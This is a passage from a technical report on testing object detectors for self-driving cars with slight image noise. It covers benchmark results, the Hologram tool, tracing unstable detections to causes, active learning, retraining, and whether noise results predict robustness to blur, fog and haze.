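In both the 2019 and 2026 results, the backbone matters more than the parts that follow it. Pathak and colleagues found that detectors with similar backbones kept similar shares of their AP even when the rest of the design differed, with 3 exceptions out of 23. They saw a similar pattern with salt-and-pepper noise and with ISO noise, which imitates a camera set to high sensitivity. This is plausible, since a head cannot recover details that the backbone has lost.

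Larger detectors also tended to keep more of their AP. On COCO, the correlation between model size and the share of AP kept ranged from 0.68 to 0.78, depending on the kind of damage. But the larger models also tended to have transformer backbones, so size alone may have a weaker effect than these correlations suggest.

Pretraining data made less difference. Four versions of MM-Grounding-DINO with the same small backbone but different pretraining data kept between 58% and 61% of their AP under pixelation. How the training images look may matter more than how many there are. Michaelis and colleagues found that a Faster R-CNN model kept 64% of its AP on Pascal VOC when its backbone was pretrained on both ordinary and repainted photographs, compared with 57% after ordinary pretraining. On COCO, the share rose only from 49% to 51%.

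Fine-tuning gave mixed results. Under pixelation, fine-tuning on COCO raised the share of its performance that RegionCLIP (ResNet-50 backbone) kept from 35% to 55%, but FIBER (transformer backbone) stayed at about 62%. On FLIR's infrared images, fine-tuning made Faster R-CNN worse under noise but raised its AP on pixelated images from 38.7 to 54.9. Fine-tuning can therefore help under pixelation and hurt under noise, which limits how far the findings in *Robust Onion* apply to a noise test.

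Pathak and colleagues found that detectors kept more of their AP on objects of at least 96 × 96 pixels than on those of 32 × 32 or smaller. The detectors also did well on images with only one or two objects. These results help explain why they kept about 60% of their AP on ODinW-13, a collection of 13 small datasets, which was nearly twice the share they kept on COCO under the same pixelation. Only about 10% of the objects in ODinW-13 are very small, compared with 42% in COCO.

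Pixelation makes small objects especially hard to detect. Shrinking an image to an eighth of its width reduces a pedestrian 32 pixels wide to 4 pixels, and enlarging the image again does not restore the lost detail. Independent noise leaves more of the pedestrian's outline intact, so object size probably matters less, but the noise should still affect small objects more than large ones, as in the linear model.

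On COCO, how often a class appeared in the dataset had almost no correlation (about 0.02) with the share of AP it kept under noise. This is another reason not to treat an unstable detection as a sign of missing training data, although a common class can still include rare types.

### Objects that a detector finds only after noise

All these AP figures combine losses with gains. *Differences in Detection* (Theodoridis, Schilling and Maucher, 2026) separates the two. Its method compares two sets of detections against the same labels and sorts the labelled objects into those found in both runs, only in the first, only in the second, or in neither.

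One paper tested Mask R-CNN on COCO images with and without Gaussian noise at level 3 (σ = 0.18). The detector performed considerably worse with noise, even though its FAN backbone was designed to improve robustness. It also found some objects in the noisy images that it had missed in the clean ones, a result the paper calls "not intuitive or expected".

The linear model predicts that noise will also help a detector find some objects it had missed, because noise can lift a score that is just below the threshold. Noise can also correct a wrong class, shift a badly placed box so that its overlap with the label rises from, say, 0.48 to 0.52, or remove a neighbouring box that had suppressed the correct one. The method uses the matching rule from AP, which also counts low-scoring boxes, so some of the newly found objects may have scores too low to be useful in practice.

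If the detector draws a box around a real pedestrian only in the noisy run, it missed her in the original footage. A reviewer who looks only at detections lost under noise will overlook these misses, which may be just as useful as examples.

Some added boxes that count as false positives under COCO's original labels may surround real objects. COCO's validation images have about 37,000 labelled objects, but two later projects that relabelled the same images counted 41,000 and 47,000. *Differences in Detection* does not cover added false positives, because it starts from the labelled objects.

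### Why the benchmarks are a poor guide to faint noise

None of these studies gives AP figures for noise as faint as σ = 0.01. The closest result, described earlier, is YOLOv4's failure on a single street photograph at about σ = 0.03.

Extending the benchmark curves down to faint noise would not help much, because losses and gains may nearly cancel there. Suppose the scores of real pedestrians are spread evenly around the threshold, with ρ pedestrians per unit of score, and noise changes each score by a random amount with standard deviation s. Adding up the chance of a loss over all possible margins m gives the expected number of lost detections:

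lost = ρ ∫₀^∞ Φ(−m/s) dm = ρs / √(2π) ≈ 0.4ρs

By symmetry, the noise adds as many correct detections as it removes. If there are 10 pedestrians for every 0.01 of score, then ρ = 1,000. With s = 0.03, each noisy copy of the footage loses about 12 pedestrians and gains about 12 others. Recall stays the same on average, although about 24 detections change. Stronger noise tends to lower the scores of real objects overall, so losses outnumber gains and AP falls.

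AP can also hide a loss that would matter in use. Becker and colleagues kept every box with a score of at least 0.001 when they measured AP, so a drop in a pedestrian's score from 0.6 to 0.4 may barely change AP. A detector with a threshold of 0.5 would then miss the pedestrian.

Average confidence is a poor substitute. Becker and colleagues tested whether the scores of an image's three most confident detections could reveal that the image was corrupted. They measured this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen corrupted image is rated more likely to be corrupted than a randomly chosen clean one, which is 50% for guessing. Confidence from one version of RetinaNet reached only 53% at level 1 and 78% at level 5. The most confident detections in an image usually have large margins, so a tester can learn little from them about the weak ones.

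Two detectors with similar AP may also have different weak cases. In another experiment, Theodoridis and colleagues compared a Mask R-CNN with a convolutional backbone to one with a transformer backbone on clean COCO images. Their AP was close, and the convolutional model found more objects overall, but each found objects the other missed. A list of one model's unstable detections is therefore not a reliable guide to another's.

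For a test with faint noise, the most useful comparison is with another detector run on the same footage and noisy copies. This could be the previous version of the tester's own model or a public model such as Faster R-CNN. If the flip rate rises from 1.5% in the old version to 3% in the new one, the increase is worth investigating, provided it is larger than the variation between scenes.

The published averages can still help testers check their software. A tester can run MMDetection's public Faster R-CNN model on COCO and see whether it scores about 36.3 on clean images and 18.2 over the full set of corruptions. The second figure may vary slightly because the corruptions are random, but a large difference from either number suggests a mistake in the setup.

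## Tracing unstable detections to a cause and retraining

After a noise test lists unstable detections, or flags, developers want to know what caused them and whether new training images would fix the errors. Edge Case Research built its tool Hologram to help with both. Nearly everything published about Hologram comes from the company, its partner Ansys or interviews with the company's founders, so the reported successes are its makers' claims rather than independent results.

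### How Hologram gets from footage to retraining

The first patent application dates from November 2018. The abstract of *Systems and Methods for Evaluating Perception System Quality* (2021) covers only the comparison between two runs, at least one of them on altered data. A later application by Koopman and three co-inventors, *Automated Identification of Training Data Candidates for Perception Systems*, adds the steps that follow:

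1. The software stores the differences between the two runs in a database of candidate defects.
2. A filter picks out the candidates that interest the engineers.
3. Human labellers draw the correct boxes in the selected scenes.
4. The developers add these scenes to the training data and retrain the detector.
5. The software tests the new detector on the same footage and compares the new candidates with the old ones.

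The application gives the example of a filter that keeps only weaknesses on pedestrians more than 250 pixels tall. If the camera's focal length is 1,000 pixels, a person 1.7 m tall appears that large at a distance of 6.8 m. The filter is sensible because the image contains plenty of detail at that size, so distance does not explain why slight noise makes the detector miss the person.

In some versions of the process, the software sends each selected scene straight to the labellers without anyone trying to work out why the detector failed. This saves expert time, but it can waste labels on objects that are merely dim or half hidden.

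Ansys built Hologram into its product SCADE Vision, and its magazine, Ansys Advantage (2020), describes a process in which analysts look for causes. A chart of the drive shows baseline detections in grey, weak detections in orange and missed objects in red. According to MfgRobots, orange is a sign that the detector may need retraining, and red is a cue for the analyst to look for what triggered the failure. The magazine calls the red cases false negatives, but a person still has to confirm that the object is real.

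The chart also shows how a detection changes over time. If a box flickers orange for a few frames before turning steadily green, the detection was unstable when the object first came into view. A stop sign detection that repeatedly weakens, disappears and returns suggests a systematic problem. Analysts can tag these cases with suspected triggers, such as glare, low contrast or leaves behind the sign, and check whether detections of other stop signs in front of trees are also unstable.

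### What the developers found

The reported failures come from the EE Times article reposted by MfgRobots, Koopman's 2018 slides, the Ansys magazine, and Koopman's later essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*. Only some of these failures are clearly connected to the test.

| Reported failure | Account | Connection to Hologram |
|---|---|---|
| Stop sign missed against a cluttered background | MfgRobots | Shown as Hologram output |
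| False detection on a lane marking, with a real bicyclist missed | Koopman, slides | Likely |
| Person missed next to a light pole | Koopman, slides | Likely |
| Unspecified object missed in front of a dark vehicle | Koopman, slides | Likely |
| Trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing | Koopman, essay | Not stated |
| Construction worker in a neon yellow vest missed | Ansys Advantage | Not stated |

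The three entries from the slides count as "likely" because they directly follow a slide about what the team was learning with Hologram. Their captions do not mention the tool, and that slide describes the technology as still in development.

Neither account of the yellow-clothing case says that a noise test revealed it. Koopman says it came from his team's work on an early perception system, which had apparently not been trained in rain or in construction zones. The magazine tells a very similar story, which may be the same case, to explain why neural networks need testing. Koopman still uses the example in his slides for *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* (2026), which list people dressed in yellow as a familiar object with a new attribute.

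None of these accounts gives the detector's version, the amount of footage, the number of flags or the share of flags that were false alarms. They show that the developers found plausible failures, but not how often Hologram finds them or whether a simpler search would have found the same ones.

### From a flag to a cause

The following procedure can turn a list of flags into a tested explanation:

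1. Group the flags by class, size, colour and background. Count each person or object once, not once per frame.
2. Compare each group with stable detections of the same class and size.
3. Form a hypothesis about the cause, and list other explanations that would produce the same pattern.
4. Change only the suspected factor in the images and see whether the detections change.
5. Check the result on new, labelled scenes without added noise.

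The yellow-clothing case shows how this works. The numbers here are invented. Suppose the baseline run on a city's footage contains 5,200 people, each counted once, and noise makes 278 of them unstable. A reviewer notices many yellow vests among the flags. Sorting all the people by clothing and height gives this table:

| Height in the image | Unstable, in yellow | Unstable, other clothing |
|---|---|---|
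| Under 80 pixels | 45 of 150 (30%) | 150 of 1,000 (15%) |
| 80 pixels or more | 3 of 50 (6%) | 80 of 4,000 (2%) |
| All | 48 of 200 (24%) | 230 of 5,000 (4.6%) |

Overall, people in yellow are about five times as likely as others to have unstable detections. But three-quarters of them are small in the image, compared with a fifth of the others. If the others had the same mix of sizes, 0.75 × 15% + 0.25 × 2% = 11.8% of them would have unstable detections. So size accounts for more than a third of the gap, and people in yellow are still about twice as likely to have unstable detections as others of the same size.

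A pattern found this way may be a coincidence. A reviewer who tries 40 groupings can expect about two to look unusual at the 5% level even if none has a real effect. The pattern justifies further tests but doesn't yet establish a cause.

Colour is also only one possible explanation. People in yellow vests often stand among cones and barriers or bend over their work, and their vests usually have reflective strips. *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group, describes tests of three cars' crash-prevention systems with a pedestrian dummy. Two of the cars did not slow at all when the dummy wore reflective strips that marked out its limbs. The tests used whole vehicles in dim light or darkness, so they don't show what a detector does with a yellow vest by day, but they give testers a reason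 to examine the strips and the colour separately.

To do that, the tester takes 100 labelled images of people in yellow vests and changes the yellow to blue, keeping the brightness, folds and strips as they were. Suppose the detector finds 58 of the people in the original images and 92 in the edited ones:

- 54 are found in both versions.
- 38 are found only in blue.
- 4 are found only in yellow.
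- 4 are found in neither.

Only the 42 people whose result changed can show whether colour made a difference. If it made none, they should split about evenly, like coin tosses. A split as uneven as 38 to 4 would happen by chance less than once in a million trials.

Editing an image can leave visible edges or odd textures, so the tester also needs controls. One is to change green jackets to blue, which should make little difference. Another is to turn ordinary jackets yellow. If the detector then misses people it had found before, the evidence that colour is the cause becomes much stronger. The tester can also remove the strips but keep the yellow, to check whether the strips are the cause instead.

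In the last step, the tester runs the detector on new footage without added noise. Suppose the tester labels 200 people in yellow vests and 200 others of similar size, and the detector finds 142 of the first group (71%) and 186 of the second (93%). The difference is 22 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 7, so the tester has found a failure mode that affects ordinary images. A difference close to zero would have meant that the vests only made detections more sensitive to noise.

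Counting the people in yellow clothes in the training data would help explain the result. If there are almost none, a training gap is likely. If there are thousands, adding more may not help, and the developers should look for another cause, such as wrong labels.

### Automating the search in simulation

In a simulator, software can change one factor without leaving traces of editing. *Automated Identification of Training Data Candidates for Perception Systems* describes a system that uses this approach to look for causes. When the detector shows a weakness in a simulated scene, the system generates related scenes with altered settings, such as an object's colour, size or viewing angle, the background's brightness and texture, glare, fog, and how much of the object is hidden.

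If the alteration affects the detections, the system changes the same setting further; otherwise it tries another one. Cases without a clear cause go to a person. The application allows the system to change several settings at once, which may speed up the search but makes the result harder to interpret. If the simulator turns a vest blue and removes the fog, an improvement could come from either change.

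A detector that works well on real pedestrians may also fail in simulation because the simulated pedestrian is badly drawn. The same application therefore includes a check that compares the simulated object with labelled pictures of real ones. If the match is poor, the developers correct the simulation before they attribute the failure to the detector. Even if the match is good, the final check should use real footage.

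### How many flags are worth reviewing

A noise test is only useful if its flags lead to real weaknesses more often than a search that takes less work would. The simplest measure is the yield, the share of reviewed flags that turn out to be real weaknesses. The tester has to define "real" beforehand. One reasonable definition is an error on the recorded image, or a clearly visible object that the detector barely finds.

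Reviewing the most dramatic flags first would exaggerate the yield, so the tester should draw them at random. If 60 of 200 are real, the yield is 30%, and its 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 200) = 0.064

or about 6 percentage points. With 5,000 flags in total, the tester can expect roughly 1,500 real ones, give or take about 300. The uncertainty is larger if many flags come from the same scene. The tester should also report how many separate failure modes the 60 flags represent.

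The yield means little without a comparison. Suppose reviewers also check 200 random frames and 200 frames in which a detection scores between 0.4 and 0.6, close to the threshold of 0.5. To keep the comparison fair, each flag also stands for one frame, and the reviewers don't know which list a frame came from. The results might be:

| How the frames were chosen | Real weaknesses | Yield | Margin of error |
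|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the noise test | 60 of 200 | 30% | 6 points |
| Low-confidence detection | 44 of 200 | 22% | 6 points |
| At random | 8 of 200 | 4% | 3 points |

The noise test clearly does better than random choice here. If each frame takes a minute to review, the reviewer finds a weakness every 3.3 minutes instead of every 25. The difference between the noise test and choosing low-confidence frames is 8 points, with a margin of error of about 9, so it could be due to chance. Reducing that margin to 4 points would require about 900 frames from each list.

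Picking frames by low confidence is hard to improve on because it needs only the baseline run, while a noise test may need 20 more. The two methods also pick some of the same frames, since a detection that scores just above the threshold is often unstable. To see what the noise test adds, the tester can review the frames that only one method picked. The most interesting ones contain detections that scored well above the threshold in the baseline run but disappeared when noise was added.

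Ansys Advantage claims that SCADE Vision finds problems 30 times as fast as manual analysis, but doesn't explain how this was measured. That speedup is possible if the comparison was with looking through footage at random, where weaknesses are rare. But that comparison would not show that altering the images works better than sorting them by confidence.

### Choosing training images by inconsistent detections

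Researchers have tested a related idea, active learning, in more detail. It uses a detector to help choose which unlabelled images people should label next. The researchers then retrain the detector and compare its accuracy with that of one trained on the same number of randomly chosen images. In several studies, they chose images on which the detector gave inconsistent results after a small change.

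The closest match to a noise test comes from Kao, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Localization-Aware Active Learning for Object Detection*. They added Gaussian noise at six levels, from σ = 0.03 to σ = 0.19, and measured each box's stability as its average overlap with the closest box in each noisy image. For example, overlaps of 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.50 would give a stability of 0.73. They scored each image by averaging the stability of its boxes, giving more weight to confident ones. They preferred images with unstable boxes and uncertain classes.

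The experiments started with 500 labelled images from Pascal VOC and added 200 per round. The proposed methods, including one that used no noise, reached the same accuracy with up to 25% fewer labelled images. This is encouraging, but even the weakest noise was three times as strong as σ = 0.01. The method with noise also used class uncertainty, so noise alone does not account for the saving.

Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Consistency-based Active Learning for Object Detection*, compared both the boxes and the class scores. Their main method flipped, rotated and shrank the images and covered parts of them. They also tried Gaussian and salt-and-pepper noise, and concluded that the method did not depend on a particular kind of change. With Faster R-CNN, it beat random choice by an average of 2.9 AP points on Pascal VOC 2007, 2.8 on VOC 2012 and 0.8 on COCO, with larger gains for classes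 that were harder to detect. Part of the advantage came from an extra step that favoured images with under-represented classes, which added 0.9 points in one test on VOC 2012.

Yu and colleagues scored images for consistency from 0 (no agreement) to 2 (complete agreement) and got the best results by labeling those that scored near 1.3, rather than the least consistent ones. One example shows why. The detector found a dog reliably in both versions of an image, but it also produced two poor boxes, a "tv" in one version and a "car" in the other. The software paired these two boxes and gave them a very low score, even though the detector had nothing to learn about the dog.

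Rivera, Stratil and Lienkamp (2025), in *Inconsistency-based Active Learning for LiDAR Object Detection*, had a similar experience with laser scans of streets. They mirrored each scan and compared the number of boxes:

inconsistency = |N₁ − N₂| / max(N₁, N₂)

where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of boxes in the original and mirrored scans. A change from 2 boxes to 4 scores 0.5, while a change from 20 to 22 scores only 0.09. Choosing the most inconsistent scans first did worse than random choice when only 20% to 40% of the data was labelled. When they began with the least inconsistent scans that still showed some difference, the detector matched the accuracy of random choice with half as many labels.

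However, their graphs for each class show the best of three training runs, which may make the method look more reliable than it is. The method also didn't help much with cyclists, where a training gap seemed most likely because they made up less than 5% of the labels. With up to 40% of the data labelled, none of the three versions tested led to better cyclist detection than choosing the data to label at random.

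Results also depend on how the detector was trained. In *Not All Labels Are Equal*, Elezi, Yu and colleagues (2021) chose images whose class scores changed when the image was flipped. For the weakest classes, this gave relative gains over random choice of up to 24% for bottles, 14% for potted plants and 18% for chairs. But the detector had also been trained to give consistent answers on the unlabelled images. Without that training, choosing inconsistent images gave an AP of 63.3 after the first round, against 64.2 for random choice. The two methods were level in the fourth round, and choosing inconsistent images was about one point ahead after the fifth.

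Elezi and colleagues suggest that inconsistency is informative only if the detector has already been trained to remove it. An ordinary detector may be inconsistent on many images because it never had that training. If so, a long list of flags from such a detector is a weaker guide to useful training images than the Hologram patent assumes.

These studies support using inconsistency to choose some of the training images, but they don't support labelling only the most unstable scenes. A mix of strongly flagged, moderately flagged and random frames is safer. The studies started with detectors trained on a few hundred or a few thousand images. A mature detector has fewer errors left to find, so its gains could be different.

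### Retraining on the failures

In *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?*, Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner (2022) searched for a detector's failures and then retrained it. They first trained a YOLOv3 detector on about 10,000 labelled images of crowds and kept another 5,000 for the search. They changed the brightness, contrast, colour and sharpness of these 5,000 images, and also flipped, shifted, resized and cropped them. An image counted as a failure if the changes reduced its AP to at most 60% of the original value, or at most 30% in a stricter version.

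The search found several thousand failures, and the team added them to the training data. Averaged over ten retrained detectors, AP on clean test images rose by 26%, from 43.5 to about 55. On the 15 corruptions of the 2019 benchmark, it rose by 37%, from 25.3 to about 35.

These gains are large, but the experiment does not show that finding failures caused them. The retrained detectors had seen more images than the original, including many altered versions. A detector trained on the same number of randomly chosen images with the same alterations might have improved almost as much, but the study did not include one. The search also needed labels to calculate AP, and it did not add pixel noise.

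Some testers judge how thorough a test is by its neuron coverage, the share of a network's units that the test activates. Pavlitskaya and colleagues found no benefit from requiring that failures increase coverage. On the corrupted images, the average gain was 37% with this requirement and 39% without it.

A fair trial of retraining would compare at least two retrained detectors. One would train on 1,000 flagged scenes and the other on 1,000 random scenes, with the same settings and several training runs each. A third, trained on 1,000 low-confidence scenes, would show whether the noise was needed to choose useful scenes. All versions should keep the old training data. When Rivera and colleagues trained only on the newly selected scans in each round, the result was 5.8% worse than with random selection.

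The test scenes must be ones that no version of the detector has trained on. The patent application describes repeating the noise test on the same footage, but the retrained detector has already seen the correct boxes for many of those scenes. The number of flags could therefore fall even if the detector still misses yellow vests elsewhere.

In the yellow-clothing example, the developers would first check whether retraining had raised recall for people in yellow above 71%, then whether recall for other people had stayed near 93%. They would also check whether the detector now mistakes yellow signs for people, the opposite of the error Koopman describes, in which a system treats anything yellow as a road sign. Careless retraining could cause this, and adding images of yellow signs and barriers without people would reduce the risk.

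Developers also need to decide when to stop labelling more data. *Automated Identification of Training Data Candidates for Perception Systems* gives an example in which a round of labelling counts as meaningful progress if precision improves by 0.5% and recall does not get worse. Without such progress, the developers change the model instead, for example by adding layers or adjusting the training settings.

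A limit of 0.5% is very small for most test sets. If precision is 90% on 5,000 detections, its margin of error is about 0.8 percentage points. Testing both versions on the same images reduces this uncertainty, but two training runs on identical data can also differ by more than half a point. A rule based on overall precision and recall could also stop the process too early. If one person in 200 wears yellow, raising recall for that group from 71% to 93% raises overall recall by only about 0.1 points. The developers should apply a separate rule to each failure mode they are trying to fix.

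Retraining may fail even when the cause is clear. Koopman warns that new training data might not correct the behaviour, and cites a school district that tried, without success, to help train Waymo's robotaxis to stop for school buses. That case involves driving behaviour as well as detection. Koopman speculates that the problem lies in end-to-end systems, in which one network learns to turn camera images into driving decisions.

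## Whether noise results predict blur, weather and other structured changes

Noise results help predict how well a detector handles some changes that damage fine detail, including certain kinds of blur. They are poor predictors for fog and low contrast, so a detector that loses almost no pedestrians under slight noise may still lose many in fog. There is little reason to expect them to predict how well a detector finds a pedestrian who is half hidden by a van or dressed in unusual clothes.

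### The same response to noise, a different response to blur

Two tiny detectors show why. Each scores a row of four grey pixels with a weighted sum, as in the linear model. The first has weights (1, 1, −1, −1), so it compares the left half of the row with the right half. The second has weights (1, −1, 1, −1), so it responds to fine stripes. The first gives the row (0.6, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4) a score of 0.4, and the second gives the same score to (0.6, 0.4, 0.6, 0.4).

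Both sets of weights have a length of 2, so noise with standard deviation σ gives either score a standard deviation of 2σ. With the same threshold, the two detectors therefore lose their objects equally often in a noise test, but blur and glare affect them differently. Blur that replaces the first two pixels with their average and the last two with theirs leaves the first score at 0.4 but lowers the second to 0. Glare that brightens the right half of each row by 0.1 lowers the first score to 0.2 and doesn't change the second.

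Adding a pattern d to the pixel values changes the score by w·d, which depends on how well the pattern lines up with the weights w. The effect of independent noise depends only on the length of w, which stays the same if the weights are rearranged. A noise test therefore shows how sensitive a score is overall, but not which patterns it is sensitive to.

Engineers usually describe such patterns by their spatial frequency. The Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves, from broad areas of light and dark (low frequencies) to fine stripes (high frequencies). Photographs have most of their energy in the low frequencies, while independent noise has the same average energy in every wave.

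A grey patch of 100 × 100 pixels is a sum of 10,000 such waves, so each wave receives only 1/10,000 of the noise's energy. At σ = 0.01, the noise changes the strength of each wave by about 0.01. Brightening every pixel by 0.01 changes individual pixels by about as much as the noise does, but it affects only the uniform wave, whose strength changes by 0.01 × √10,000 = 1, which is 100 times the noise's effect on that wave. Slight noise therefore barely tests how a detector reacts to broad changes in light.

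### Which corruptions improve after training with noise

Ford and colleagues had noticed that training image classifiers with Gaussian noise made them handle noise and many kinds of blur better, but fog and low contrast worse. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) investigated whether frequency could explain this.

Classifiers can use detail that people hardly see. One classifier was trained on ImageNet photographs with all but the high frequencies removed, which left almost nothing visible, and it still reached 50% accuracy. A classifier that relies on such faint detail is likely to be vulnerable to noise, because noise easily obscures the detail.

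To describe a corruption, they subtracted the original image x from the corrupted image C(x) and measured how much of the difference lay in the high frequencies:

high-frequency share = ‖H(C(x) − x)‖² / ‖C(x) − x‖²

H is a filter that keeps only the high frequencies, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared pixel values. The share is large for noise and for many kinds of blur, and small for fog and changes in contrast.

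They then compared ordinary classifiers with versions trained on noisy images. For each batch of training images they picked a random noise level, up to σ = 0.1 for CIFAR-10 and σ = 0.4 for ImageNet. The table shows some of the results, as percentage accuracy averaged over five severity levels.

| Test images | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, trained with noise | ImageNet, ordinary | ImageNet, trained with noise |
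|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3 | 93.7 | 76.2 | 74.3 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 42.9 | 68.2 |
| Impulse noise | 54.3 | 83.1 | 42.1 | 67.9 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.5 | 41.9 | 52.2 |
| Pixelation | 73.2 | 89.8 | 58.3 | 61.7 |
| Defocus blur | 84.6 | 83.7 | 50.2 | 52.9 |
| Zoom blur | 80.5 | 81.6 | 36.6 | 36.5 |
| Brightness | 94.9 | 92.4 | 69.8 | 66.9 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 57.2 | 47.4 |
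| Contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 44.5 | 35.8 |

Training with Gaussian noise made the classifiers much better at handling other kinds of noise. Results for blur were mixed. Performance improved on both datasets for glass blur, which imitates the view through frosted glass, but hardly changed for zoom blur. For motion blur, which was tested only on CIFAR-10, it got worse by almost 4 points. The classifiers did much worse on fog and contrast changes. On CIFAR-10, the error rate under fog rose from 10% to 28%.

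Noise training raised average accuracy across all the corruptions tested from 77.3% to 82.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 50.9% to 57.4% on ImageNet, but almost all of the improvement was in handling noise. When the three kinds of noise are left out of the average, the gains shrink to 0.8 and 0.3 points, because gains and losses on the other corruptions nearly cancelled.

*Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) gives a plausible reason for the overlap between noise and blur: both damage the high frequencies, noise by adding to them and blur by weakening features such as edges. A classifier that has learned to rely less on fine detail can handle either better, but it then depends more on the broad areas of light and dark, which fog and low contrast weaken.

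Two further experiments by Yin and colleagues support this explanation. In the first, they added one wave at a time to the test images and counted the errors. The ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The version trained with noise was far more robust to high frequencies but slightly worse at the very lowest. In the second, they filtered random noise to keep only a narrow band of low frequencies, which makes it look coarse and cloudy. The ordinary classifier made less than half as many errors under this noise as the one trained with fine noise, so robustness to fine noise doesn't guarantee robustness even to coarse noise.

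Frequency does not explain everything, however. Yin and colleagues designed a "fog noise" that had the same typical strength as fog at every frequency. Training a classifier with it lowered accuracy under simulated fog from 96.1% to 90.9% at the mildest level and from 74.3% to 46.3% at the strongest. Fog reduces contrast by moving every pixel towards the same pale grey, whereas fog noise adds random clouds unrelated to the scene. Yin and colleagues suggest that classifiers can learn to ignore high frequencies fairly easily but not low ones, because low frequencies contain so much of the information in a photograph.

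These results also show that a tester who ranked models by a noise test could choose one that is much worse in fog. One of the ImageNet classifiers was trained with AutoAugment, a mixture of many image transformations from which the team had removed brightness and contrast changes. It scored 58.0% under Gaussian noise, while the classifier trained with noise scored 69.6%. Under fog, the AutoAugment classifier scored 65.3% and the noise-trained classifier scored 47.4%.

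The study compares five versions of the ImageNet classifier, which form ten pairs. In eight pairs, the version that did better under Gaussian noise also did better under glass blur. For fog, this was true of only four pairs, about what guessing would give. Five versions are too few for a reliable estimate. The team also deliberately pushed some of them towards high or low frequencies, which probably makes the rankings under noise and under other corruptions disagree more than they would among ordinary models.

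Training on a wider range of image changes can reduce the conflict. *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2022) added waves of many frequencies to AugMix, a method that mixes several image transformations. On CIFAR-10, the combination made a classifier much less sensitive to disturbances at all frequencies.

### How far training on one change carries over to another

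Other studies found less transfer than Yin and colleagues did, even between similar corruptions. Kotyan and Vargas (2023) review several in *Towards Improving Robustness Against Common Corruptions in Object Detectors Using Adversarial Contrastive Learning*. Geirhos and colleagues (2018) trained classifiers further on one kind of corruption and found no improvement on other kinds. Vasiljevic and colleagues (2017) found that training on one type of blur was not enough to handle other types.

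This seems to conflict with the large gains on shot and impulse noise in the table above. One possible reason is that Yin and colleagues trained their classifiers with noise that varied from none to strong. A network trained with noise of a single kind and strength might learn to recognise that texture instead of learning to ignore fine grain in general.

In a more demanding version of the experiment on CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues trained a network on every available corruption except one, then tested it on the one they had left out. Accuracy rose from 56.8% to 85.0% for glass blur and from 54.3% to 90.2% for impulse noise, but only from 90.0% to 90.6% for fog. The set contains several kinds of blur and noise, so a network trained without glass blur is still trained on defocus and zoom blur. Fewer of the corruptions resemble fog, although accuracy on fog also had less room to improve. Transfer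 seems to depend on how closely the corruptions used in training resemble the new one.

All of this evidence comes from classifiers, but detectors show some of the same effects. *Defending Object Detection Models Against Image Distortions* (2024) reports that adding noise to training images can make a detector more robust but reduces its performance on clean images. It also reports that simulated snow reduced the accuracy of a YOLOv4 detector by 26.55% on Pascal VOC.

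In the infrared experiments by Medeiros and colleagues, fine-tuning on FLIR worsened a detector's performance under noise but improved it under pixelation. The results conflict even though pixelation, like blur, removes fine detail, which should make it one of the changes for which a noise test is most informative.

Training a detector on simulations of the change it will face can help. Kotyan and Vargas describe work by Volk and colleagues (2019), who searched for simulated rain that made a detector fail and added images with varied artificial rain to its training data. The detector then did better on photographs of real rain. Developers concerned about rain therefore have more reason to train and test with rain than with noise.

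A simple simulation of rain may still leave out some of its effects. *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that rain affects detection through droplets on the lens and reflections on the road. Adding streaks to an image does not reproduce either of these effects.

### Haze and defocus that depend on distance

Realistic haze and defocus are harder to simulate than noise because their strength depends on how far away each object is. *Putting image manipulations in context*, the 2018 NREC study of person detectors, estimated these distances from stereo images, which show a scene from two cameras side by side.

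A nearby object appears in noticeably different positions in the two images, and a distant one in almost the same position. If F is the focal length in pixels, B the distance between the cameras and δ the shift in pixels, then the distance to the object is

d = FB / δ

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and cameras 0.3 m apart, a shift of 30 pixels means the object is 10 m away, and a shift of 6 pixels means 50 m.

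Once the software knows the distance, it can add haze. A common model is

y = tx + (1 − t)A, with t = e^(−βd)

where x is the original pixel value, A is the brightness of the haze, β is its density and t is the share of light from the object that gets through. At β = 0.02 per metre, t is 0.82 at 10 m and 0.37 at 50 m. A pedestrian who is 0.2 darker than the wall behind her is only 0.16 darker at the first distance and 0.07 at the second. A simpler program that uses t = 0.6 everywhere would give 0.12 in both cases, which is too harsh on the near pedestrian and too mild on the far one.

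Defocus follows a different rule. An out-of-focus point becomes a small disc, whose diameter in pixels is roughly

c = FD × |1/d − 1/d₀|

Here D is the diameter of the lens opening and d₀ is the distance at which the camera is in focus. If a fault leaves a lens with a 2.5 mm opening focused at 0.5 m, the disc is 4.8 pixels wide for an object 10 m away and 5.0 pixels wide for one 50 m away. For a camera like this, blurring the whole image equally is a good substitute for depth-based blur, except for very close objects, but adding haze equally over the whole image is a much poorer substitute for real haze.

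The NREC team tested several leading person detectors of the time on labelled images, using both common image changes and the new depth-based haze and defocus. Both types sometimes made performance drop catastrophically even though people could barely see the change. The team also reports that in some cases they could predict robustness to the depth-based changes without depth data. Based on the calculation above, this seems more likely to work for defocus than for haze, but a measurement is needed to confirm it.

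The most striking examples come from MS-CNN, a detector that looks for objects at several scales. The team picked the images on which moderate blur and haze changed its performance most. In each of them, the rate of false positives that a user would have to accept to keep detecting the person rose by three to five orders of magnitude. If the user originally had to accept one false positive in 10,000 images, they would now have to accept between one in ten images and ten in every image. No practical threshold could compensate for an increase that large. These are the worst cases, so they show how severe a failure can be but not how often it happens.

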